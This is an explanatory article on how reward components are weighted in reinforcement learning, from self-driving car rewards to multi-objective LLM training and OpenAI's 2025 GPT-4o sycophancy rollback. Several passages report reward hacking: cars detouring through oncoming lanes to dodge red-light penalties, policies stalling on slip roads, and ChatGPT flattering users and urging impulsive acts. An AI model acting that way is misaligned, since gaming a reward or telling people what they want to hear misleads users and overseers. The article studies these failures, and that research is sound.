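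Other parts of driving are harder to weight. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when it is safe. Progress is also hard to weight, because a passenger left halfway to a pharmacy does not get half the benefit of the trip. Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi service that cancels half its trips than one that always stops halfway, though a reward for distance covered would be the same for both.

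Abouelazm and colleagues favour rulebooks, which rank rules by priority instead of weighting them. A car choosing between two actions would first compare them on the most important rule, such as avoiding collisions, and consider comfort only if the actions were equal on every rule above it. This removes the need for a number like c, but someone still has to decide the order. A strict order can also make the car too cautious, since even a tiny reduction in collision risk would justify any delay.

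### Newer driving rewards

Rewards published since 2021 still penalize collisions too lightly by this calculation. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car earns 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, c, the ratio of collision penalty to arrival reward, is 0.4 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a person. Driving would score better than staying parked even if almost five trips in seven ended in a collision with another vehicle. The calculation leaves out smaller rewards for speed and progress, and any risk control outside the reward.

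Whether the drive continues after a collision matters as much as the size of the penalty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision. The car can continue after a collision, so one that collides once and then reaches the goal scores +0.25, more than the 0 a parked car gets. If a collision ended the drive, the car would score −0.75, less than the parked car.

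*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates the reward over 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the road, −5 replaces everything it earned in that period, including any reward for progress. Within the period, a crash therefore always scores below standing still, however fast the car was going. The break-even odds still depend on how large −5 is compared with the reward for 3.2 seconds of good driving.

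Weights that seem cautious can be hard to interpret. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives keeping a safe distance a weight of 0.8, and progress and an auxiliary term 0.2 each, because safety was the priority. Safety gets two thirds of the total weight, but readers can't infer a crash rate from that share. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applied at every time step, two steps of idling would add up to a penalty of 7, more than the base penalty for a collision.

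### Why trained cars can be much safer than the reward requires

The break-even distance marks the worst driving that still scores better than staying parked. It does not predict how a trained car will drive, because a car that can avoid a crash by giving up only a little reward scores higher if it does.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained Apple's Gigaflow system by self-play, with copies of the same policy controlling all the traffic. After covering 1.6 billion km in simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, also in simulation. Each simulated driver received its own randomly chosen reward weights as an input. As a result, some drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and every car had to learn to cope with both.

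In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu used a similar reward. A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, with waypoints about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision subtracted a weight between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. At the maximum weight and 50 km/h, a collision loses 2.4 points and a kilometre of waypoints earns 3.6, so a car breaks even if it crashes about once every 660 metres, leaving out small rewards such as the one for keeping to the lane. The trained cars drove much farther than that between crashes. On three sets of CARLA routes, one of the team's two models had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which is broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

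The weights matter more when driving cautiously takes longer. In the Tartu reward, a one-second delay loses the car about 0.05 points of progress. Slowing down for a second therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a crash by about 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on how many waypoints the car would miss by crashing. Few passengers would accept a 1% risk of a crash to save one second. A car trained with this reward can drive very well in ordinary traffic and still take risks of this size when the situation is unclear.

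Training conditions can also change the crash rate a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the rate of at-fault collisions with simulated drivers was 42.8% for cars trained on 10 maps and 3.2% for cars trained on 10,000. For cars trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

More reward components do not guarantee safer driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars for 100 billion steps with two rewards. One covered only the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both produced few collisions when the surrounding cars used the same policy, but not when those cars followed a different driving model.

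### Cars that learn not to move

The main objection to very large crash penalties is that they can stop a car from learning to drive at all. A beginner crashes often, so the quickest way to raise its reward is to stay still, and a car that never moves gets no practice. The table shows the average reward for driving, with 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for staying parked:

| Trips completed safely | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 1,000 |
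|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −99.1 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −9.0 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

At c = 1,000, a car that completes 99% of its trips still does better by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a permanently low penalty. A penalty low enough for a car that is still learning is too low for one that drives well. They suggest giving the car a good enough policy to start from, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the table, a developer could start at c = 1, move to 10 once the car completes 99% of its trips, and move to 1,000 at 99.99%. Some language-model developers also change weights during training, but Knox and colleagues are stricter in requiring the final weight to reflect how bad a crash is, whatever the car's current ability.

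Knox and colleagues had not tested this schedule, and they left it to later work to show that a car can learn under a reward that passes their checks. The Tartu team's cars trained with lenient and strict crash weights together, some of them close to zero. For testing, the team set every reward coefficient to its maximum. Even the highest crash weight was low by Knox and colleagues' standard, so the experiment does not show that a car could learn with a c of 100,000.

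### The other checks

Comparing drives and calculating break-even odds are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The other six are:

- **Rewards for method instead of outcome.** A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.
- **Loopholes.** A car that earns points for progress may learn to drive in circles.
- **Missing qualities.** If nothing in the reward covers passenger comfort, the car may brake and accelerate harshly.
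- **Double counting.** A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent.
- **Tuning by trial and error.** Weights adjusted until the car drives well may suit only the conditions of the test.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, its time steps, how it discounted future rewards and what ended a drive.

Failing the comparison, the break-even test or either of the first two checks shows a fault in the reward. Failing any of the last four checks is a reason to look more closely.

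At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a particular way of driving, often keeping to the centre of the lane. In the racing game, the researchers noticed that their car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, still lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, along with collisions and speed.

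The Tartu researchers deliberately gave no penalty for running a stop sign, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations in the CARLA simulator. In 62% of them, no other vehicle required the car to give way. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in the other 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

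The simulator penalized running a red light only when the car crossed a line drawn across its own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane. The weight on red lights was already at its maximum, and raising it further would only have increased the incentive to take this detour. Extending the line across the whole road would make the penalty apply to the detour too. Most of the other violations occurred because the training simulator and CARLA use different rules for when a car has passed the light.

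Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating driving rewards other than these checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand. A person can easily compare two drives but cannot list every loophole that might arise in a city. They suggest using programs that generate dangerous situations. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of drives into a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviour matches a person's. The paper warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

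### Tuning weights by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked how the driving rewards were designed. All eight teams that answered had started with a weighted sum, trained a car, and adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably.

Adjusting the reward after watching trial runs fits it to one training method and one length of training. Final training runs are often longer than the trial runs, and other researchers may reuse the reward with a different method. It also makes comparisons between methods unfair, because the method used during tuning has an advantage. Knox and colleagues see two good reasons to change a reward after watching the results. A developer may have learned something new about what good driving is, or may be adjusting temporary rewards that only help the car to learn.

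Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

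Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted rewards whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 at almost every step, while one that leaves to find food risks becoming thirsty on the way. The best policy is therefore to drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable alone. Most participants had considered how good each state was, but few had considered how the rewards would add up. The driving rewards that favoured a crash contained the same mistake.

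Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted it. Each of the 15 had abandoned a reward that, with at least one of three standard training methods, did clearly better than the one they submitted.

Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned from them, then ranked them again after changing only the discount on future rewards. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. Correlations between rankings from different training methods ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The grid is far simpler than a road, so the exact figures may not apply to driving, but they give little reason to expect that weights tuned in one setup will suit another.

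Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already proposed a method for handling such rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, where several goals would fit that evidence, the agent acts cautiously.

Language models can now tune rewards themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as a short program, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the program after seeing the results. The first rounds brought the largest gains. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights and brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers also tested 30 refinements to the process, of which only four clearly helped.

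Policies with high scores did not always behave well. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but all nine looked unnatural to the people who reviewed the recordings, though only two researchers did so. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well but was clearly dangerous. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automated tuning makes it easier to search for weights, so the measure that guides the search has to be right.

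### Wrong weights and more capable models

A mistake in the weights may do no harm until a model becomes good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, an Atari aircraft game and blood-sugar control. For each, they wrote a true reward, trained policies of different sizes on a faulty version, and measured the results with the true reward.

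In four of the nine faulty rewards, the components were right and only the weights were wrong:

| Simulation | Component with too little weight | True reward fell | Sudden failure in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health | No | No |
| Aircraft game | Smooth movement | No | No |

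Only the weak penalty for lane changes caused a sudden failure. Above a certain model size, the policy's behaviour changed and the true reward dropped sharply, which was hard to predict from the results of smaller models.

The other five faulty rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too narrow an area, and four of them lowered the true reward. In the best-known case, average speed replaced commuting time. Small models let a car merge onto a motorway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. In this small sample, wrong weights did less damage than wrong measurements. Similarly, in the cleaning-robot example of Skalse and colleagues, weights could be somewhat wrong without changing the best plan.

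The study's results for the aircraft game seem to conflict. Its summary table lists no harm from giving smooth movement too little weight, but when the researchers trained a policy on that reward for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The table may reflect only the effect of model size. If so, a set of weights can pass a test with larger models and still fail when training continues.

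Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller model. In the two traffic tests with wrong reward weights, their best detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. On other faults, some of the same detectors did little better than chance.

These policies were tiny by current standards, and later evidence is indirect. In early trials, the Tartu team found that model size made little difference to how well its cars drove, but it did not test whether size affected reward hacking. When Yuan and colleagues weighted rewards equally in language models, the more capable model got worse and the weaker one improved, although the weaker one had more parameters. A developer who tunes weights on a small model or a short run should therefore repeat the test on the model and training length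 intended for release.

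## Changing the balance during and after training

A developer can test many sets of weights and still find that none of them gives the desired balance. Suppose a model can write three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0 |
| Terse | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither the thorough nor the terse answer beats the balanced one on both accuracy and brevity. But if accuracy has a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w, the thorough answer's total is w, the terse answer's is 1 − w, and the balanced answer's is 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never has the highest total.

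In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this limit as one reason to change the weights during training. They write that fixed weights provably miss results wherever the trade-off curve bends inward, as it does at the balanced answer.

### Mixtures of answers

The argument is incomplete because a language model randomly samples its answers. A model that gives the thorough answer half the time and the terse one half the time averages 0.5 on both qualities, which is better than 0.4. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that, for policies that choose randomly, the trade-off curve never bends inward and weighted sums with positive weights can reach every point on it. The result does not hold for policies that always do the same thing in the same situation.

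A mixture does not help a user who needs every answer to be balanced. *gTLO* (2022), a study of reinforcement learning with several goals, notes that scoring the average result can differ from averaging the scores of individual results. The two are the same when the score is a weighted sum. But if the score is the lower of accuracy and brevity, the mixture's average result, 0.5 on both, scores 0.5, although each answer in the mixture scores 0. The balanced answer scores 0.4. A developer who wants each answer to be balanced therefore has to score each one with something other than a weighted sum. The formula that Ryu and colleagues used for precision and coverage would work here, since at β = 1 it also gives the balanced answer 0.4 and the other two 0.

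Training may also fail to find the right mixture. With no KL penalty, the half-and-half mixture is a best policy only at exactly equal weights, where it ties with always being thorough, always being terse and every mixture of the two. At an accuracy weight of 0.51, the best policy is always thorough. Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarization, which makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

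largest value of weight × (best possible average − actual average)

In the example, one action scores 0.2 on the first quality and 0.8 on the second, and the other action scores the reverse. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two qualities, the best policy under this formula takes the second action about 70% of the time. A KL penalty also turns the sudden switch into a gradual change. With a beta of 0.1 and equal weights, if the thorough, terse and balanced answers start out equally likely, the best policy gives the balanced answer 16% of the time.

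### Dynamic Reward Weighting

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first keeps the developer's weights and gives larger rewards when training extends the trade-off curve. After each step, the program tests the model on held-out questions. It keeps a list of the versions that no other version beats, and measures the area under the curve they form (a volume if there are three qualities). It then multiplies every total reward in the next step by

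0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in area)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 if the area did not grow and always stays below 2. Suppose the list holds one version that scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity, which covers an area of 0.32. A new version that scores 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the area, so the multiplier is 0.77.

Multiplying every rollout's reward by the same number changes the size of the training step but not the balance between reward components. In the original form of GRPO, the multiplier has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels it.

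The second method starts with equal weights and changes them. At each step, the program calculates a gradient for each component, meaning the change to the model's parameters that would raise that component fastest. It multiplies each gradient by the sum of all the gradients (a dot product) to get the component's influence. The influence is high if the component can still improve quickly or if improving it also helps the others. The weights then change by the rule

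new weight = old weight × exp(η × influence / μ)

and the program rescales them to add up to one. Here η is the learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly. The table shows one update for an invented model with only two parameters, with η / μ at 0.1. The three gradients add up to (2, 3).

| Component | Gradient | Influence | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
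| Accuracy | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Conciseness | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three pass-or-fail rewards for these qualities. The conciseness reward compared an answer's length with the average of earlier rollouts. The clarity reward only checked for words such as "first" and "second" that mark steps in the reasoning. They trained the model with GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, and compared each of their own methods with three sets of fixed weights.

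The first method beat fixed weights on all three qualities in four of nine comparisons and did worse on at least one quality in the other five. One of the four wins came with GRPO. If those runs used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, that difference was due to chance.

The second method looks better at first. The researchers ran it with a falling learning rate and almost no limit on the size of each update, and trained new fixed-weight models for comparison. The table also includes the equal-weight models from the first experiment, which had a constant learning rate and the usual limit on update size. Each figure is an average over the versions on a run's trade-off curve.

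| Training | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal, first experiment | 83.2% | 687 | 93.5% |
| GRPO | Equal, second experiment | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| GRPO | Set from gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | Equal, first experiment | 79.8% | 872 | 99.4% |
| REINFORCE | Equal, second experiment | 76.0% | 1,336 | 85.0% |
| REINFORCE | Set from gradients | 80.2% | 1,202 | 86.8% |
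| RLOO | Equal, first experiment | 82.0% | 720 | 94.0% |
| RLOO | Equal, second experiment | 82.0% | 847 | 93.7% |
| RLOO | Set from gradients | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |

The gradient method shortened answers by 10% to 25% compared with the equal weights in the second experiment, and it never lowered accuracy. Compared with the equal weights in the first experiment, most of that reduction disappears, and with REINFORCE those fixed weights gave much shorter and clearer answers than the gradient method. Ordinary training settings therefore mattered at least as much as how the weights were set.

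During training, the conciseness weight fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. This fits a separate test in which the researchers trained on one component at a time, and conciseness reached its best level by about step 165 and clarity only after step 240. The gradient method needed about 6 fewer steps out of 70 to reach its trade-off curve, but a run took 24 hours on eight GPUs, versus 14 for the first method. With two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and neither method helped much.

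Changing the weights during training may help the model learn faster or avoid getting stuck, but none of this shows that it overcomes the limit in the opening example. Once the weights settle, training again maximises a fixed weighted sum, and the balanced answer still has a lower total than one of the others.

### Stage-Aware Weighting

Calculating a separate gradient for every component takes a lot of compute. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights from the scores alone. Its method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, divides the standard deviation of each component's scores in a training batch by their average to get the coefficient of variation. Each component's weight is its share of the sum of these coefficients. A component that gives nearly every answer the same high score therefore gets a small weight.

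The researchers argue that the small differences left in such a component are mostly noise. The table follows one of their examples, in which the whole batch is four answers. The model has almost mastered one component and is just starting to learn the other.

| Answer | Mastered component | New component | GRPO advantage, equal weights | GRPO advantage, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +1.73 |
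| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Only answer 1 shows any progress on the new component. With equal weights, random variation in the mastered component cancels out that advantage, and training reinforces answer 2 instead. The coefficient of variation is 0.02 for the mastered component and 1.73 for the new one, so the method gives the new component almost 99% of the weight.

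He, Bi and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, using the same correctness and format rewards as NVIDIA's GDPO study. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. The model learned the format sooner with the adjusted weights. The table shows accuracy on a newer version of the Berkeley leaderboard and the time per training step.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Seconds per step, 3B model |
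|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 34.6% | – |
| GRPO | 32.6% | 36.3% | 119 |
| GRPO, weights from gradients | 33.4% | 35.6% | 344 |
| GRPO, Stage-Aware Weighting | 33.5% | 36.4% | 122 |
| GDPO | 33.8% | 35.6% | 124 |
| GDPO, weights from gradients | 33.9% | 36.4% | 357 |
| GDPO, Stage-Aware Weighting | 34.0% | 36.6% | 125 |

Stage-Aware Weighting added between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points. These gains are small, but so is the effect of reinforcement learning itself in this experiment. The difference in time per step is much clearer. Stage-Aware Weighting added less than 3%, while the gradient method of Lu and colleagues added 159% to 189%.

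On a summarisation task with a combined score out of 20 for quality and conciseness, Stage-Aware Weighting raised the score from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The same language model scored the summaries in training and in the test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

### Learning progress and priorities

A component's coefficient of variation measures how much its scores still differ, not how important the component is. This makes little difference for a format reward, because a model that gets the format right 99% of the time has little left to learn. It can make more difference for a safety reward, because the 1% of answers that are still unsafe may be the most harmful ones.

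He, Bi and colleagues suggest that developers express priorities through separate weights, which the program multiplies by the adjusted ones. This does not fully preserve the priorities. Suppose safety has four times the priority of helpfulness, 99% of answers pass the safety test and 50% pass the helpfulness test. For a pass-or-fail component, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, and the coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 1. A component's influence under GRPO is its weight times its standard deviation:

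| Weights | Influence of safety | Influence of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 and 1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Adjusted | 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The adjustment reduces safety's influence relative to helpfulness by a factor of ten. If more answers later fail the safety test, the weight rises again immediately because the method recalculates it for every batch. But at a pass rate of 90%, the coefficient of variation is still only 0.33.

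The weights also depend on where a scale starts. The method needs positive averages, so it subtracts the lowest possible score from any component that can be negative. If a score could in theory fall to −9 but in practice is 0 or 1, the shifted scores are 9 and 10. With equal numbers of each, the shift reduces the coefficient of variation from 1 to 0.05. He, Bi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tested the method with only two rewards at a time.

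The gradient method of Lu and colleagues chooses weights to improve the unweighted sum of all the components, and does not assume that the developer has any priorities. Different starting weights would still have an effect, because the ratio between two weights always contains their starting ratio as a factor, but the updates can outweigh that factor.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use the developer's weights to limit the correction made when goals conflict. They trained models on ranked pairs of summaries, without reinforcement learning. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer, so improving quality and improving brevity required opposite changes. An existing method searches for a training step that improves both. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, that method gave brevity a large share of the correction,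 which pulled training towards the less important goal.

The researchers capped each goal's share at its assigned weight. At the same weights, their method improved Llama-3.1-8B on both quality and brevity, while an ordinary weighted sum improved only quality. They also proved that training settles only where no small change would improve the original weighted sum, so the developer's weights still define the goal.

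With other methods, a developer could adjust the weights according to learning progress early in training, then return them to their intended values before training ends. Knox and colleagues proposed such a schedule for driving, in which the collision penalty rises to its true value.

### Different balances for different users

A children's tutor and a tool for security researchers may need different balances between helpfulness and caution. The simplest solution is to train a separate model for each. The developer can then test each model before release, but the number of models grows quickly. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two components, 66 for three and 286 for four. The alternatives are cheaper to train:

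| Approach | Training needed | Extra cost per answer | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model for each balance | One run per balance | None | The weights used in training |
| One model that reads the weights | One longer run | A short addition to the prompt | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Changes added to a finished model | Two runs per quality | None | −1 to +1, in steps of 0.5 |
| A choice among several answers | Only the models that score answers | Several answers for each one used | Harm weights from 0 to 2 |

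### Writing the weights into the prompt

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Google DeepMind used Multi-Objective Online Direct Preference Optimization (MO-ODPO) to train one model to follow whatever weights it receives. At each step, the program draws random weights rounded to one decimal place, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and puts them before the user's request. The model writes two answers, and reward models score both without seeing the weights. The program picks the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores, and training makes that answer more likely for that request and those weights.

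Tests on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, at all 11 settings from 0 to 1, gave results spread evenly along the trade-off curve. When a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, the model advised against it and listed the risks at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and refused at 0.2. At 0.8, a model trained with a rival method, which also puts weights in the prompt but uses ordinary reinforcement learning, gave tips for a fake résumé.

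Only one competing method covered a wider range of trade-offs than MO-ODPO. It trained a specialist model for each quality and averaged their parameters in the desired proportions. However, each specialist did poorly on the quality it had not trained on, and the averaged models made worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO. With two qualities, both methods used about the same amount of training.

The distribution from which the program draws random weights affects how well the model can be steered. When the task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. Drawing mostly middling weights for a summarization task produced nearly the same balance at every setting. Gupta and colleagues fixed both problems by choosing a different distribution for each task, so developers have to check for these problems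 on each new task.

All 11 test settings could also occur in training, so the experiment does not show how the model would respond to a weight of 0.25 or to weights that add up to more than one. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as input, gives some reason for caution, because on one of its problems the policy settled on a few local solutions and did not reliably generalise to the rest of the trade-off curve. Gupta and colleagues write that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it. Since the weights are ordinary text, a developer who uses them for safety also has to stop users from writing their own.

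### Adding preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, change the parameters of a finished model directly. From the same starting model, they train one copy to prefer helpful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones, using the same data with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first gives a preference vector for helpfulness. They make another for harmlessness in the same way, and then calculate

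new model = starting model + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

Changing a or b takes seconds and needs no GPU. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as the researchers varied a and b from −1 to +1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Training the four copies took 4 hours, compared with 19 hours for Safe RLHF on the same hardware. With a and b both set to 1, the new model refused 10% of harmless factual questions, while the Safe RLHF model refused 21%. People preferred the new model for helpfulness, but the Safe RLHF model did slightly better on harmlessness, winning 55% of its comparisons compared with the new model's 52%.

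The numbers a and b scale changes to the model's parameters rather than weighting rewards, so a ratio of two to one does not mean that one quality is worth twice as much as the other. Each untested setting produces a new model whose behaviour has to be measured. Performance peaked at around 1, but how to choose the numbers in general remains an open problem.

Vectors can also interfere with each other. The researchers added two more vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, one for supportive counselling and one for honesty. Separate preference models scored the results, so figures can be compared only within a column.

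| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

All four qualities end up better than in the starting model, but adding the counselling vector to the other three cut helpfulness by more than half and cancelled some of the gain in honesty. The method is also risky because it involves training a deliberately harmful model, and anyone who has the harmlessness vector can subtract it instead of adding it.

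### Adjusting the balance as the model answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate several answers to each request, and show the user the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested this with the λ their search had found on a small set of prompts, which was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. At a λ of 0, the chosen answers were very harmful. At 2.0, they were less helpful than at 0.6 and only marginally less harmful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

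The weights here are not an input to the model, so none can fall outside the range it was trained on. However, they can only select among the answers the model generates, so no value of λ can yield a safe answer if the set doesn't contain one. If only 5% of the model's answers to a request are safe, a set of 8 has a 34% chance of containing at least one safe answer, and a set of 64 has a 96% chance.

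The choice of judge can hide the effect of λ. Scores from the reward and cost models changed clearly between λ = 0 and λ = 2.0, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating general quality. A developer checking a change of balance needs a judge that can distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness.

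Other methods adjust the probability of each token as the model writes, so they don't need to generate several full answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tried three of these methods. By the reward and cost models' scores, all three gave less harmful but also less helpful answers than the model before any safety training. One used a reward model trained on complete answers, which is poorly suited to scoring partial ones. These methods usually need a special reward model for each quality, and *MATO* (2026) points out that such models take a lot of resources to obtain as users' preferences change. *UniARM* (2026) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the weights as input and guides an unchanged language model. That reward model has to learn what each set of weights means, so it may have the same trouble with unfamiliar weights as a policy given them in its prompt.

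## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

Researchers who study reward weights usually change one thing at a time and measure the result. A company updating a commercial chatbot tends to combine many changes in one release, and people then use the chatbot in ways no test covers. OpenAI has described two cases in which changes to ChatGPT's rewards led to unwanted behaviour. In 2025 the model flattered its users, and in 2026 it kept mentioning goblins.

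### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes to training separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model before release. OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. The update also added a reward component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

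OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model praised its users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

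On May 2, OpenAI wrote that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new component probably added to the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Both accounts may be true. Lowering the weight would have been enough if that was the only problem, but if several harmless-looking changes added up, OpenAI also needed a better way to test combinations. Outsiders can't settle this without the reward weights. It is also unclear how new the user ratings were, since OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company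 normally trained its models.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the existing reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 towards the flattering answer. The last column uses the first section's formula for the best policy, with a beta of 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

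| Changes included | Frank answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | +0.18 | 14% |
| Any two | +0.06 | 35% |
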